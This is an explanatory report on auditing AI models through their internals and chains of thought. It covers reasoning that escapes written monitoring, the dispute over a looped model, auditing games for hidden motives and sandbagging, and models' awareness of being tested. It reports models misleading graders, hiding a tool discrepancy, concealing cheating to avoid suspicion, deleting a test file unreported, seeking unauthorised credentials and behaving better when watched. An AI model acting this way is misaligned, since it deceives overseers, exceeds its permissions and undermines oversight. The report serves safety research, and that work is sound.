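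Uncertainty signals have a similar weakness. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked them through long research tasks, in which agents search for information and often change direction. It found that signals measured before the end of a task were poor predictors of failure.

No published experiment appears to show that an internal signal increases the share of long agent tasks that a model completes. The existing tests are about saving computation or predicting failure, and those that read activations used fairly small open models.

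### Checks that ignore the internals

An external check examines the result or the written steps and needs no access to activations. If the check catches every error and raises no false alarms, errors no longer compound. A model that gets 90% of steps right and retries after each failure needs about 1,111 attempts to complete 1,000 steps, provided its retries aren't bound to fail in the same way. Without the check, its chance of getting all 1,000 steps right would be practically zero.

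Mathematics has a check that comes close to this ideal. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, on 20 November 2026. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If an unchecked text of that length averaged one fatal error per ten million lines, it would have less than a one in five chance of being correct. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that they certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann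 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it.

None of these checks required knowing how Claude found the proof. The proof would be just as valid if Claude's chain of thought had been unfaithful and its activations full of signs of error. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

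Other external checks are less complete. A software test can run in seconds and doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program, but it covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Voting needs no expert. The model answers several times, and the most common answer is used. This beat the probe in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but it can't remove an error that most of the attempts share. On the running totals, Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly, and much less than letting the model write out its reasoning. More elaborate methods may not add much to voting. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compared the steps of several solutions and rewrote doubtful ones, which raised the number of correct answers from 116 to 118 out of 160.

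A step verifier is a model that reads each written step and judges whether it is right. It can identify the faulty step, which the probes couldn't do reliably. But it makes mistakes, and whether a step is right isn't always clear. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of about 700 steps by hand. Their judge model agreed with people on 84% of the steps, and people agreed with one another on 87%. Most of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error. A verifier may also flag a mistake that the reasoning model later corrects.

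### Work that is expensive to check

When a good external check is easy to run, an internal signal adds little, though it may save computation. It is more useful when the result is difficult or impossible to check. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. A doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right, and someone who receives a long research report might need days to verify its claims.

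In these cases an alarm can direct a reviewer's attention, and false alarms do less damage than in automatic repair. With the hypothetical detector, a reviewer would read about 59 of 1,000 steps and find 9 of the 10 errors. With the graph classifier, finding 95% of the errors would require reading about 38% of the steps in arithmetic and 81% in school mathematics, where the classifier would save little work.

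An alarm could also trigger a quick, harmless action, such as looking up a fact. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations change more erratically from layer to layer during factually wrong steps of medical reasoning than during correct ones, even among steps of similar complexity. Its method uses this signal to decide when to consult outside sources, so a false alarm results in one unnecessary search.

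The main obstacle is the training data. A detector learns from steps or answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and those labels are easiest to get in mathematics and programming, where external checks already work well. The graph classifier hardly transferred from arithmetic to word problems, and the correctness probes lost much of their accuracy when moved between mathematics and logic. For a loan model, a bank would probably have to pay experts to label errors in a few thousand steps of real loan reasoning, then test the detector on unseen cases. Even then, the detector would learn only the kinds of error that the experts had recognised. If they had accepted a plausible argument about the debt ratio that hid a decision based on the applicant's neighbourhood, the detector would learn to accept it too.

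## What can be inspected when reasoning is not written down?

Nobody can label a step right or wrong if the model never wrote it down. Every language model does some of this unwritten reasoning. Developers can increase it by getting the model to do more reasoning in each ordinary forward pass, by giving it extra tokens whose text means nothing, or by redesigning it so that it repeats layers or feeds itself numbers instead of words.

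### More work in an ordinary pass

The number of layers limits how many steps an ordinary transformer can do in one pass, but better training can reduce the number of steps needed. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. A model that has learned the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs one addition, one multiplication and a halving to get 5,050. A model can therefore stop writing out a calculation without a change to its design.

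### Tokens whose text means nothing

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to write a row of dots before the answer. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples, and each dot gives the network another position at which to check some of them. On hard enough versions of the task, models that wrote dots succeeded where models that answered immediately did not.

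A filler dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a late layer's result back to the first layer. Dots therefore allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps, which explains why they couldn't replace the written chain in the cup puzzle. Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training examples.

More recent models benefit from filler without such training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in December 2025 that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

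Ordinary sentences can also serve as filler. To test for this, an auditor could replace a chain of thought with irrelevant text of the same length, then with shorter text. If accuracy holds with the same-length text but drops with the shorter text, the model was using the token positions rather than the words.

A more worrying possibility is that a model encodes intermediate results in its choice of innocent-looking words. This would add computational depth because the words vary with the computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of such encoding in GPT-6 Astra.

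### Loops and continuous thoughts

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If *a* layers run once and a block of *k* layers runs *r* times, the depth is

*D* = *a* + *rk*

A model with 40 layers that runs 20 of them once and the other 20 four times has a depth of 20 + 4 × 20 = 100. The repetition returns results from late layers to early ones, roughly as back-patching did by hand.

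With a fixed number of loops, the depth is also fixed, and the model will still fail on a long enough list of swaps. The limit is much weaker if the number of loops can grow with the problem. In principle, if each loop did one round of merging, the model could combine a thousand swaps in about ten loops without writing anything down.

Continuous thoughts are reasoning steps represented as vectors instead of words. Normally, only the chosen token goes back into the network. A choice from 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the final state used to make that choice might consist of several thousand numbers. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues skipped the choice and fed the final state back in as the next input. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by replacing its written steps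 with these vectors a few at a time.

When it reasoned in vectors, the model scored 34.1% on school mathematics, compared with 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with none. On a logic puzzle that required searching a network of made-up categories, it scored 97.0% with vectors and 77.5% with written steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

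For a model with 40 layers, the methods compare as follows:

| Before the answer, the model | Layers in sequence | Readable steps |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing extra | 40 | no |
| processes 10 filler tokens | 40 | no |
| runs all its layers 4 times | 160 | no |
| produces 10 continuous thoughts | 440 | no |
| writes 10 tokens of reasoning | 440 | yes |

Continuous thoughts threaten monitoring most because they give the model as much computational depth as written reasoning does. The threat from looping grows only in proportion to the number of loops.

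### How much models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has tracked models' ability to reason without written steps. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures for mathematics. Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

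A separate estimate is similar but much less precise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of some length between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, so the researchers had few failures to locate the halfway point with. To get a figure, they had to assume that it would fail any problem that takes a person many hours. Even so, the rise was faster than they had forecast from data up to April 2026, when they expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

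Astra improved most on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as looking up a chain of entries in a list. This is better evidence of longer unwritten reasoning than the mathematics result alone. A student's 40 minutes on a problem include false starts and slow arithmetic, most of which a model can skip if it recognises the right theorem. The time measures how hard a problem is for people, and nobody can convert it into a number of steps inside the network.

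In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that some architectural changes also help. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

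One plausible reason is that text often states a result without the steps behind it. To predict the total at the end of a sentence about a budget, a model has to do the sum in a single pass. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish both measures. Much of this evidence is correlational, and larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers, so it's hard to separate the effect of better prediction from that of greater depth. But if the link is even partly causal, developers can't avoid the problem just by refusing to build looped models, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

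The trend weakens the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning before it can do serious harm. Models have also become better at controlling what their visible reasoning contains when told to.

### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI has said less about Astra's architecture than many accounts imply. On 2 September 2026, the day before the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He promised more details later. Hashim (2026) points out in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki didn't deny that the model uses recurrence. In the safety overview published with the model, OpenAI doesn't discuss the architecture, but it says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

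The claim that Astra repeats layers comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on 1 September, which relied on an anonymous source. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report and said that Astra's reasoning had not moved into a hidden layer. The company agreed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this wasn't intentional.

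Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra is looped, though draganover still called it "reportedly" looped as late as 5 December.

Pachocki's figure is compatible with looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented number), Astra's depth could be as much as 200, which a 50-layer model could reach by running all its layers four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses at three or four loops on similar grounds. The figure rules out dozens of passes through a deep stack. To explain the jump in the tests, an auditor would need to know how depth changed from GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be shallower than GPT-4, and the figure doesn't give that change.

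Critics worried mostly about what would follow. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reports that Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wasn't sure Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but thought that many more loops would destroy monitorability altogether. Several experts in Kahn's report feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network added that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face.

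Pachocki replied that he wanted to avoid a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He agreed that monitoring was fragile and likely to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, also doubts that looping a model's layers is especially to blame for making monitoring harder. Repeating layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the written reasoning. A larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps.

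Raschka is right that, at equal depth, a looped model has no more room for serial reasoning than an ordinary one. But adding layers requires more weights, while adding loops requires only more computing time. A developer could therefore be tempted to keep adding loops long after adding layers had become impractical, so the critics' concern about precedent is reasonable even if Astra itself uses only a few loops.

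Pachocki's explanation of the trend also has support. OpenAI's November study found that both perplexity and architecture had an effect, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that monitorability had declined in its Gemini 4 Argon. The cause matters for predicting the next model, but the decline measured in Astra is a problem for auditors whatever the cause. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 monitorability paper that Pachocki also signed, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried by the trend" and reports that he sees no good substitute for reading the chain.

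### Decoding the missing steps

When a model does not write down its reasoning, someone with white-box access can still inspect its activations. Researchers have decoded intermediate results such as "John Lennon" from the activations of ordinary models, though not always in the order of the reasoning steps.

Hao and colleagues applied GPT-2's output matrix to a continuous thought. One problem asked how far someone runs in a week if they do 3 sprints of 60 metres on 3 occasions. The likeliest tokens for the first continuous thought included "180" and "9", the results of 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, which are both sensible first steps. This is encouraging, but it is one example from a very small model that had first learned to write such steps in words. If a model were trained to reason in vectors from the start, its training would do less to keep them close to words.

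Results for looped models are less encouraging. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, studied a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on arithmetic. They tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked as the model looped, using the logit lens and a variant that passes the state through the model's own final layers. They found only limited evidence of a readable sequence of steps, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the lens. More loops also improved the model's arithmetic only slightly, so there may have been little step-by-step reasoning in the loops to find.

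An auditor can in principle use probes and sparse autoencoders on any activations, but would have to check these tools again at each loop because the same layer processes a different state each time. A direction that means "high debt ratio" in the first loop may mean something else in the fourth. An attribution graph would have to treat each loop as another set of layers, so the graph for a 40-layer model that runs its layers four times would be about as large as one for a 160-layer model.

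Continuous thoughts would cause more trouble for methods that work on text:

- Researchers resample a chain by letting the software pick different tokens. A vector involves no such pick, so they would have to add noise or insert a vector from another run.
- To plant a false debt ratio, an auditor can edit a sentence, but to plant it in a vector the auditor must first know how the model encodes debt ratios.

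Forced answering would still work, since an experimenter can stop the model after any number of vectors and ask for its answer. This would show when the model reached its decision but not why.

These studies used models with at most a few billion parameters and problems with a handful of steps, while Astra, one of the models that prompted the concern, can solve competition problems in its activations. No published study appears to have decoded unwritten reasoning of that length. Without a written chain, which often suggests where to look, researchers would also have less idea what to train a probe to find.

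### Four places to look

Four months before the Astra dispute, AISI published a wider survey of how people oversee AI systems, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names four "oversight surfaces": internal activations, the chain of thought, external actions, and communication between AI agents. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the evidence slightly differently, adding a model's memory and training for honesty. AISI judged that current methods largely work on today's systems, but that their foundations are likely to erode and newer methods aren't ready to replace them. It counted more than twenty ways this erosion could happen.

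The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason entirely in their internal state will become dominant. The main argument that they will is economic. These architectures don't have to reduce each intermediate result to a word, and loops get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. 吕 reports that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar techniques.

But researchers have repeatedly proposed recurrent networks for decades, and these have not displaced models that write out their reasoning. Continuous thoughts are also awkward to train because each one has to wait for the one before it, whereas a transformer can process a whole chain of known words in parallel. A model that loops a few times and still writes long chains, as Astra may, is a much smaller change than the takeover the experts were debating. On present evidence, a gradual loss of written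 steps seems more likely in the near term than their sudden disappearance.

How much an auditor would lose without a written chain of thought depends on the task. A model can make a single loan decision without writing out its reasoning, and an auditor can test whether neighbourhood affects the decision by changing it in matched applications. This test works equally well whether the model reasons in words or in vectors. The loss would be greater for an agent that works for days. An auditor could see which files it opened and which messages it sent, and might learn from logs what it asked other agents to do, but would have to infer the plan behind those actions. That inference is difficult because a harmful plan can begin with the same steps as an ordinary one.

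## What have audits of model internals found so far?

Auditing games test whether auditors can detect a hidden property, such as a plan, that was deliberately trained into a model. One team trains the model, and other people investigate it without knowing what the property is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can count what the auditors miss and how often they report a hidden property in a model that has none. Findings from audits of released models are harder to check because there is no known answer to compare them with.

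### A planted motive

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models would rate highly. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Its training included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, but another was disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

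Three of the four teams found the motive. All three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

Sparse autoencoders helped, but much of their value seems to have come from the data they were trained on. In a later version of the game, an AI agent acting as the auditor could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the successful autoencoder worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. Such a search engine is useful if the text exists and the auditor can get it.

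### Models that underperform on purpose

Every auditor in that game investigated a guilty model, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed guilty models, which hid their abilities, with innocent ones. Sandbagging matters to regulators because a model that hides a dangerous ability could pass a safety test and reach the public with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, models based on Llama 3.3 70B that did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that it had the ability, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it. The other three models had to score within 5 points of the models they were made from. The red team could give any of the five models distracting habits, such as overusing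 double negatives.

The auditors, called the blue team, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. They would have classified three correctly by labeling all five as not sandbagging.

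In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right, the same score as accusing every model. UK AISI counts ten detection methods in the study:

| Methods | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, prompting for full effort, posing as different users | Failed to expose the sandbaggers reliably |
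| Probes for deception | Flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but also gave false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging, sparse autoencoders, random noise inside the network | Showed some promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in every sandbagger, but sometimes improved innocent models too |
| Training on other tests, training against refusals | Did not work |

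The red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. This imitation didn't mislead the probes in the same way, but the double negatives triggered them. The blue team also struggled to judge how much to trust a probe's score because it had no models known to be sandbagging for comparison.

Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method, but its main weakness was that it couldn't distinguish hidden ability from ordinary learning. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is may not need that distinction, because they can train the model briefly on the test and measure the result whether or not it was sandbagging. This requires a correct answer to train on, and a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without having been trained to.

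Taylor and colleagues don't offer error rates because they had only ten models across a practice game and the final one, and a single blue team. The game was also harder for the auditors because the red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it and there was no chain of thought that could reveal it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Unlike a probe, a natural language autoencoder needs no target chosen in advance. It describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train it as follows:

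1. They take the activation *h* at one token and one layer of the model under study.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation *ĥ*.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring *ĥ* close to *h*, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

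They score the reconstruction as

quality = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gets it down to 0.15, the quality is 0.7. The autoencoders they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description could score well without being true, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code that carries the information in harmless-looking sentences. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Quality fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

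Many of the details in the descriptions are nevertheless wrong. The descriptions often make false claims about the prompt, such as quoting a phrase that isn't there. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But these rules come from claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. Nobody can look up what the model was "thinking", so it is uncertain how well the rules apply to claims about its thinking.

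The researchers therefore also tested descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

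The most convincing success explained why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internals showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Because the data confirmed the hypothesis, the finding doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

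Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the planted motive. This time the auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded if it found the reason behind the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and no access to training data, but less than 3% of the time without the tool, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected those habits.

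This is an improvement on a hard task, but the auditor had some help that it wouldn't get with an unfamiliar model. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had located the motive. When autoencoders were trained on a later layer, their descriptions covered particular habits but never reward models. A success rate of 12% to 15% is also hard to use in practice. Ten independent attempts would find the motive at least once 72% to 80% of the time, but an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

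When the agent could search the text that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the new tool added nothing. The agent did worse when it could also search data from later stages of training. It seemed to assume that the fault lay in this later data and mostly looked there, which was the wrong place.

### Does the model know that it is a test?

If a model recognised matched loan applications as a fairness audit, it could treat both applications in each pair alike and still discriminate against real applicants. Auditors can search the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

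Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's published report on the new model, gives figures for both stated and unstated awareness of being tested. The data came from automated audits that placed the model in staged scenarios, such as a threat of shutdown. The researchers removed scenarios that mentioned testing, then used a verbaliser to describe the activation at the start of each of the model's turns. They found no sign that the model recognised a test in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in its text, its activations or both in 7.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the split as 6.5% unstated and 0.8% stated.

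In one scenario, a user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbaliser's description included the words "safety evaluation context". In everyday coding work by Anthropic's staff, the verbaliser flagged unstated awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%). This suggests that it doesn't flag such awareness indiscriminately. But the stakes in ordinary coding are much lower than in the uranium scenario, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

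Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different model, Opus 4.6, and a different way of counting. They tested whether it would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, 16% of transcripts showed awareness, though the model never wrote that it was being tested.

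Because the method checks 50 tokens per transcript, false positives alone could easily produce such a number. If it wrongly flagged just 0.35% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 16% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.9965⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16). A comparison with real use is therefore essential. The same method flagged under 1% of conversations on Anthropic's chat site. It also flagged two of 50 coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

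The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

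| Model and setting | What was counted | Internal signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, automated audits | turns, unstated awareness only | 6.5% |
| Mythos Preview, staff coding work | turns | about 0.3% |
| Opus 4.6, destructive-coding test | transcripts, any of 50 tokens | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | transcripts, any of 50 tokens | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, real chats | transcripts, any of 50 tokens | under 1% |
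| Mythos 5.2, automated audits | transcripts scored 6 or more | 43% |

We therefore can't conclude much from the rise from 6.5% to 43%. Even for Mythos Preview alone, the share depends heavily on the unit counted. Of its separate conversations, 28.7% contained some unstated awareness. The four scores from the newer cards are easier to compare, and they suggest an increase.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether their measure changes when a model's evaluation awareness should change. The measure rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote test questions to look more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. After the rewrites, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though some of the differences were small enough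 to be chance.

So the measure probably rises and falls with the true rate of awareness, but it can't give the rate itself. On a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, it gave a lower rate than the model's own statements did, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage. At Anthropic, a separate probe for awareness in Mythos Preview agreed only weakly with the verbaliser about which turns were suspicious.

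### Does awareness change behaviour?

Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test whether o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaves differently when its chain of thought says it may be in a test. They edited the chain of thought and measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two results agree, they are fairly convincing evidence that the written suspicion itself affected what o3 did. However, this method can't test the effect of awareness that the model doesn't write down.

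To study a model's unstated awareness of being tested, researchers have to change its activations. Anthropic recorded activations from an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of similar prompts, one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't, and used the difference as a direction to suppress. It did the same for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. As a control, it used differences between paired sentences unrelated to these concepts, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

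Suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest increase was in helping users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. All Things How reports that the same kind of intervention raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

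These results fit the worrying explanation that the models behave better because they think someone is checking. But a request to buy uranium looks like a test partly because it is so obviously harmful, and the same activations might represent both the harm and the suspicion of a test. Suppressing them could make the model less alert to harm as well as less suspicious, which would explain why helping with misuse changed the most. The control with unrelated sentences rules out a reaction to any disturbance, but not this possibility. Repeating the intervention on harmful requests from real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, might help to separate the explanations.

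Another Anthropic experiment shows that strengthening such a direction can have unexpected effects. Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for unsafe code was active during the search. Moderately strengthening this feature made the model refuse the task and call it unsafe. An auditor who finds a feature for wrongdoing therefore can't assume that it encouraged the wrongdoing.

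Auditors can also tell a model that it is being tested, which requires no access to its internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They are still a more direct estimate of the effect on behaviour than cheema could find in Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports how often the model is aware of being tested but includes little on how much that awareness changes its behaviour.

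### From internal evidence to a release decision

Internal evidence has also helped auditors interpret particular lapses. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. The verbaliser described this as an attempt to mislead an automated grader, though the model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader. Anyone who read the script could see the misleading variable, so the internal evidence added only a probable motive. Anthropic didn't test whether these thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote.

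In another case, an early version of the same model wasn't supposed to read certain records but came across the right answer in an overly broad database search. It used the answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its chain of thought that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The chain of thought was enough to reveal the cheating. The activations suggest that the search itself was an honest mistake, because no feature related to cheating was active when the model wrote it, although a missing feature is weak evidence.

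The two internal tools don't always agree. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file and didn't mention it, the verbaliser repeatedly found thoughts about grading, but the sparse autoencoder found none. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may well be right, but an auditor who always dismisses the tool that found nothing could never clear a model when the tools disagree.

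It is hard to find a case in which evidence from model internals changed a release decision. The result for Opus 4.7 came closest. Anthropic said that the rise in deception needed further work, but released the model without fully resolving it. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5's internals indicated awareness that its reckless actions were transgressive as it carried them out, and released that model too.

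In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence from the models' behaviour rather than their internals. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

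Anthropic has published the most detailed internal evidence, which comes from its own models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, Apollo Research cites only awareness expressed in the models' text, which is one reason it wants outside evaluators to have access to activations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the problem that the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using outside evaluators might also reduce this problem. A verbaliser is an extreme case of it because it starts as a copy of the model it describes.

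### Pieces of a chain

The most complete account of a model's reasoning in these audits concerns one arithmetic problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

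The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. Its final answer drew more strongly on this earlier result than on the tool's output, though it used both. Signs of deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

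Two different methods therefore give the same source for the answer and roughly the same timing. Neither shows how the model computed 491, and the findings cover only a few steps of a very short task.

No published audit appears to have reconstructed the complete reasoning behind a long transcript. A natural language autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point but can't reveal the procedure that leads from one point to the next. It also requires a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which are common in real audits.

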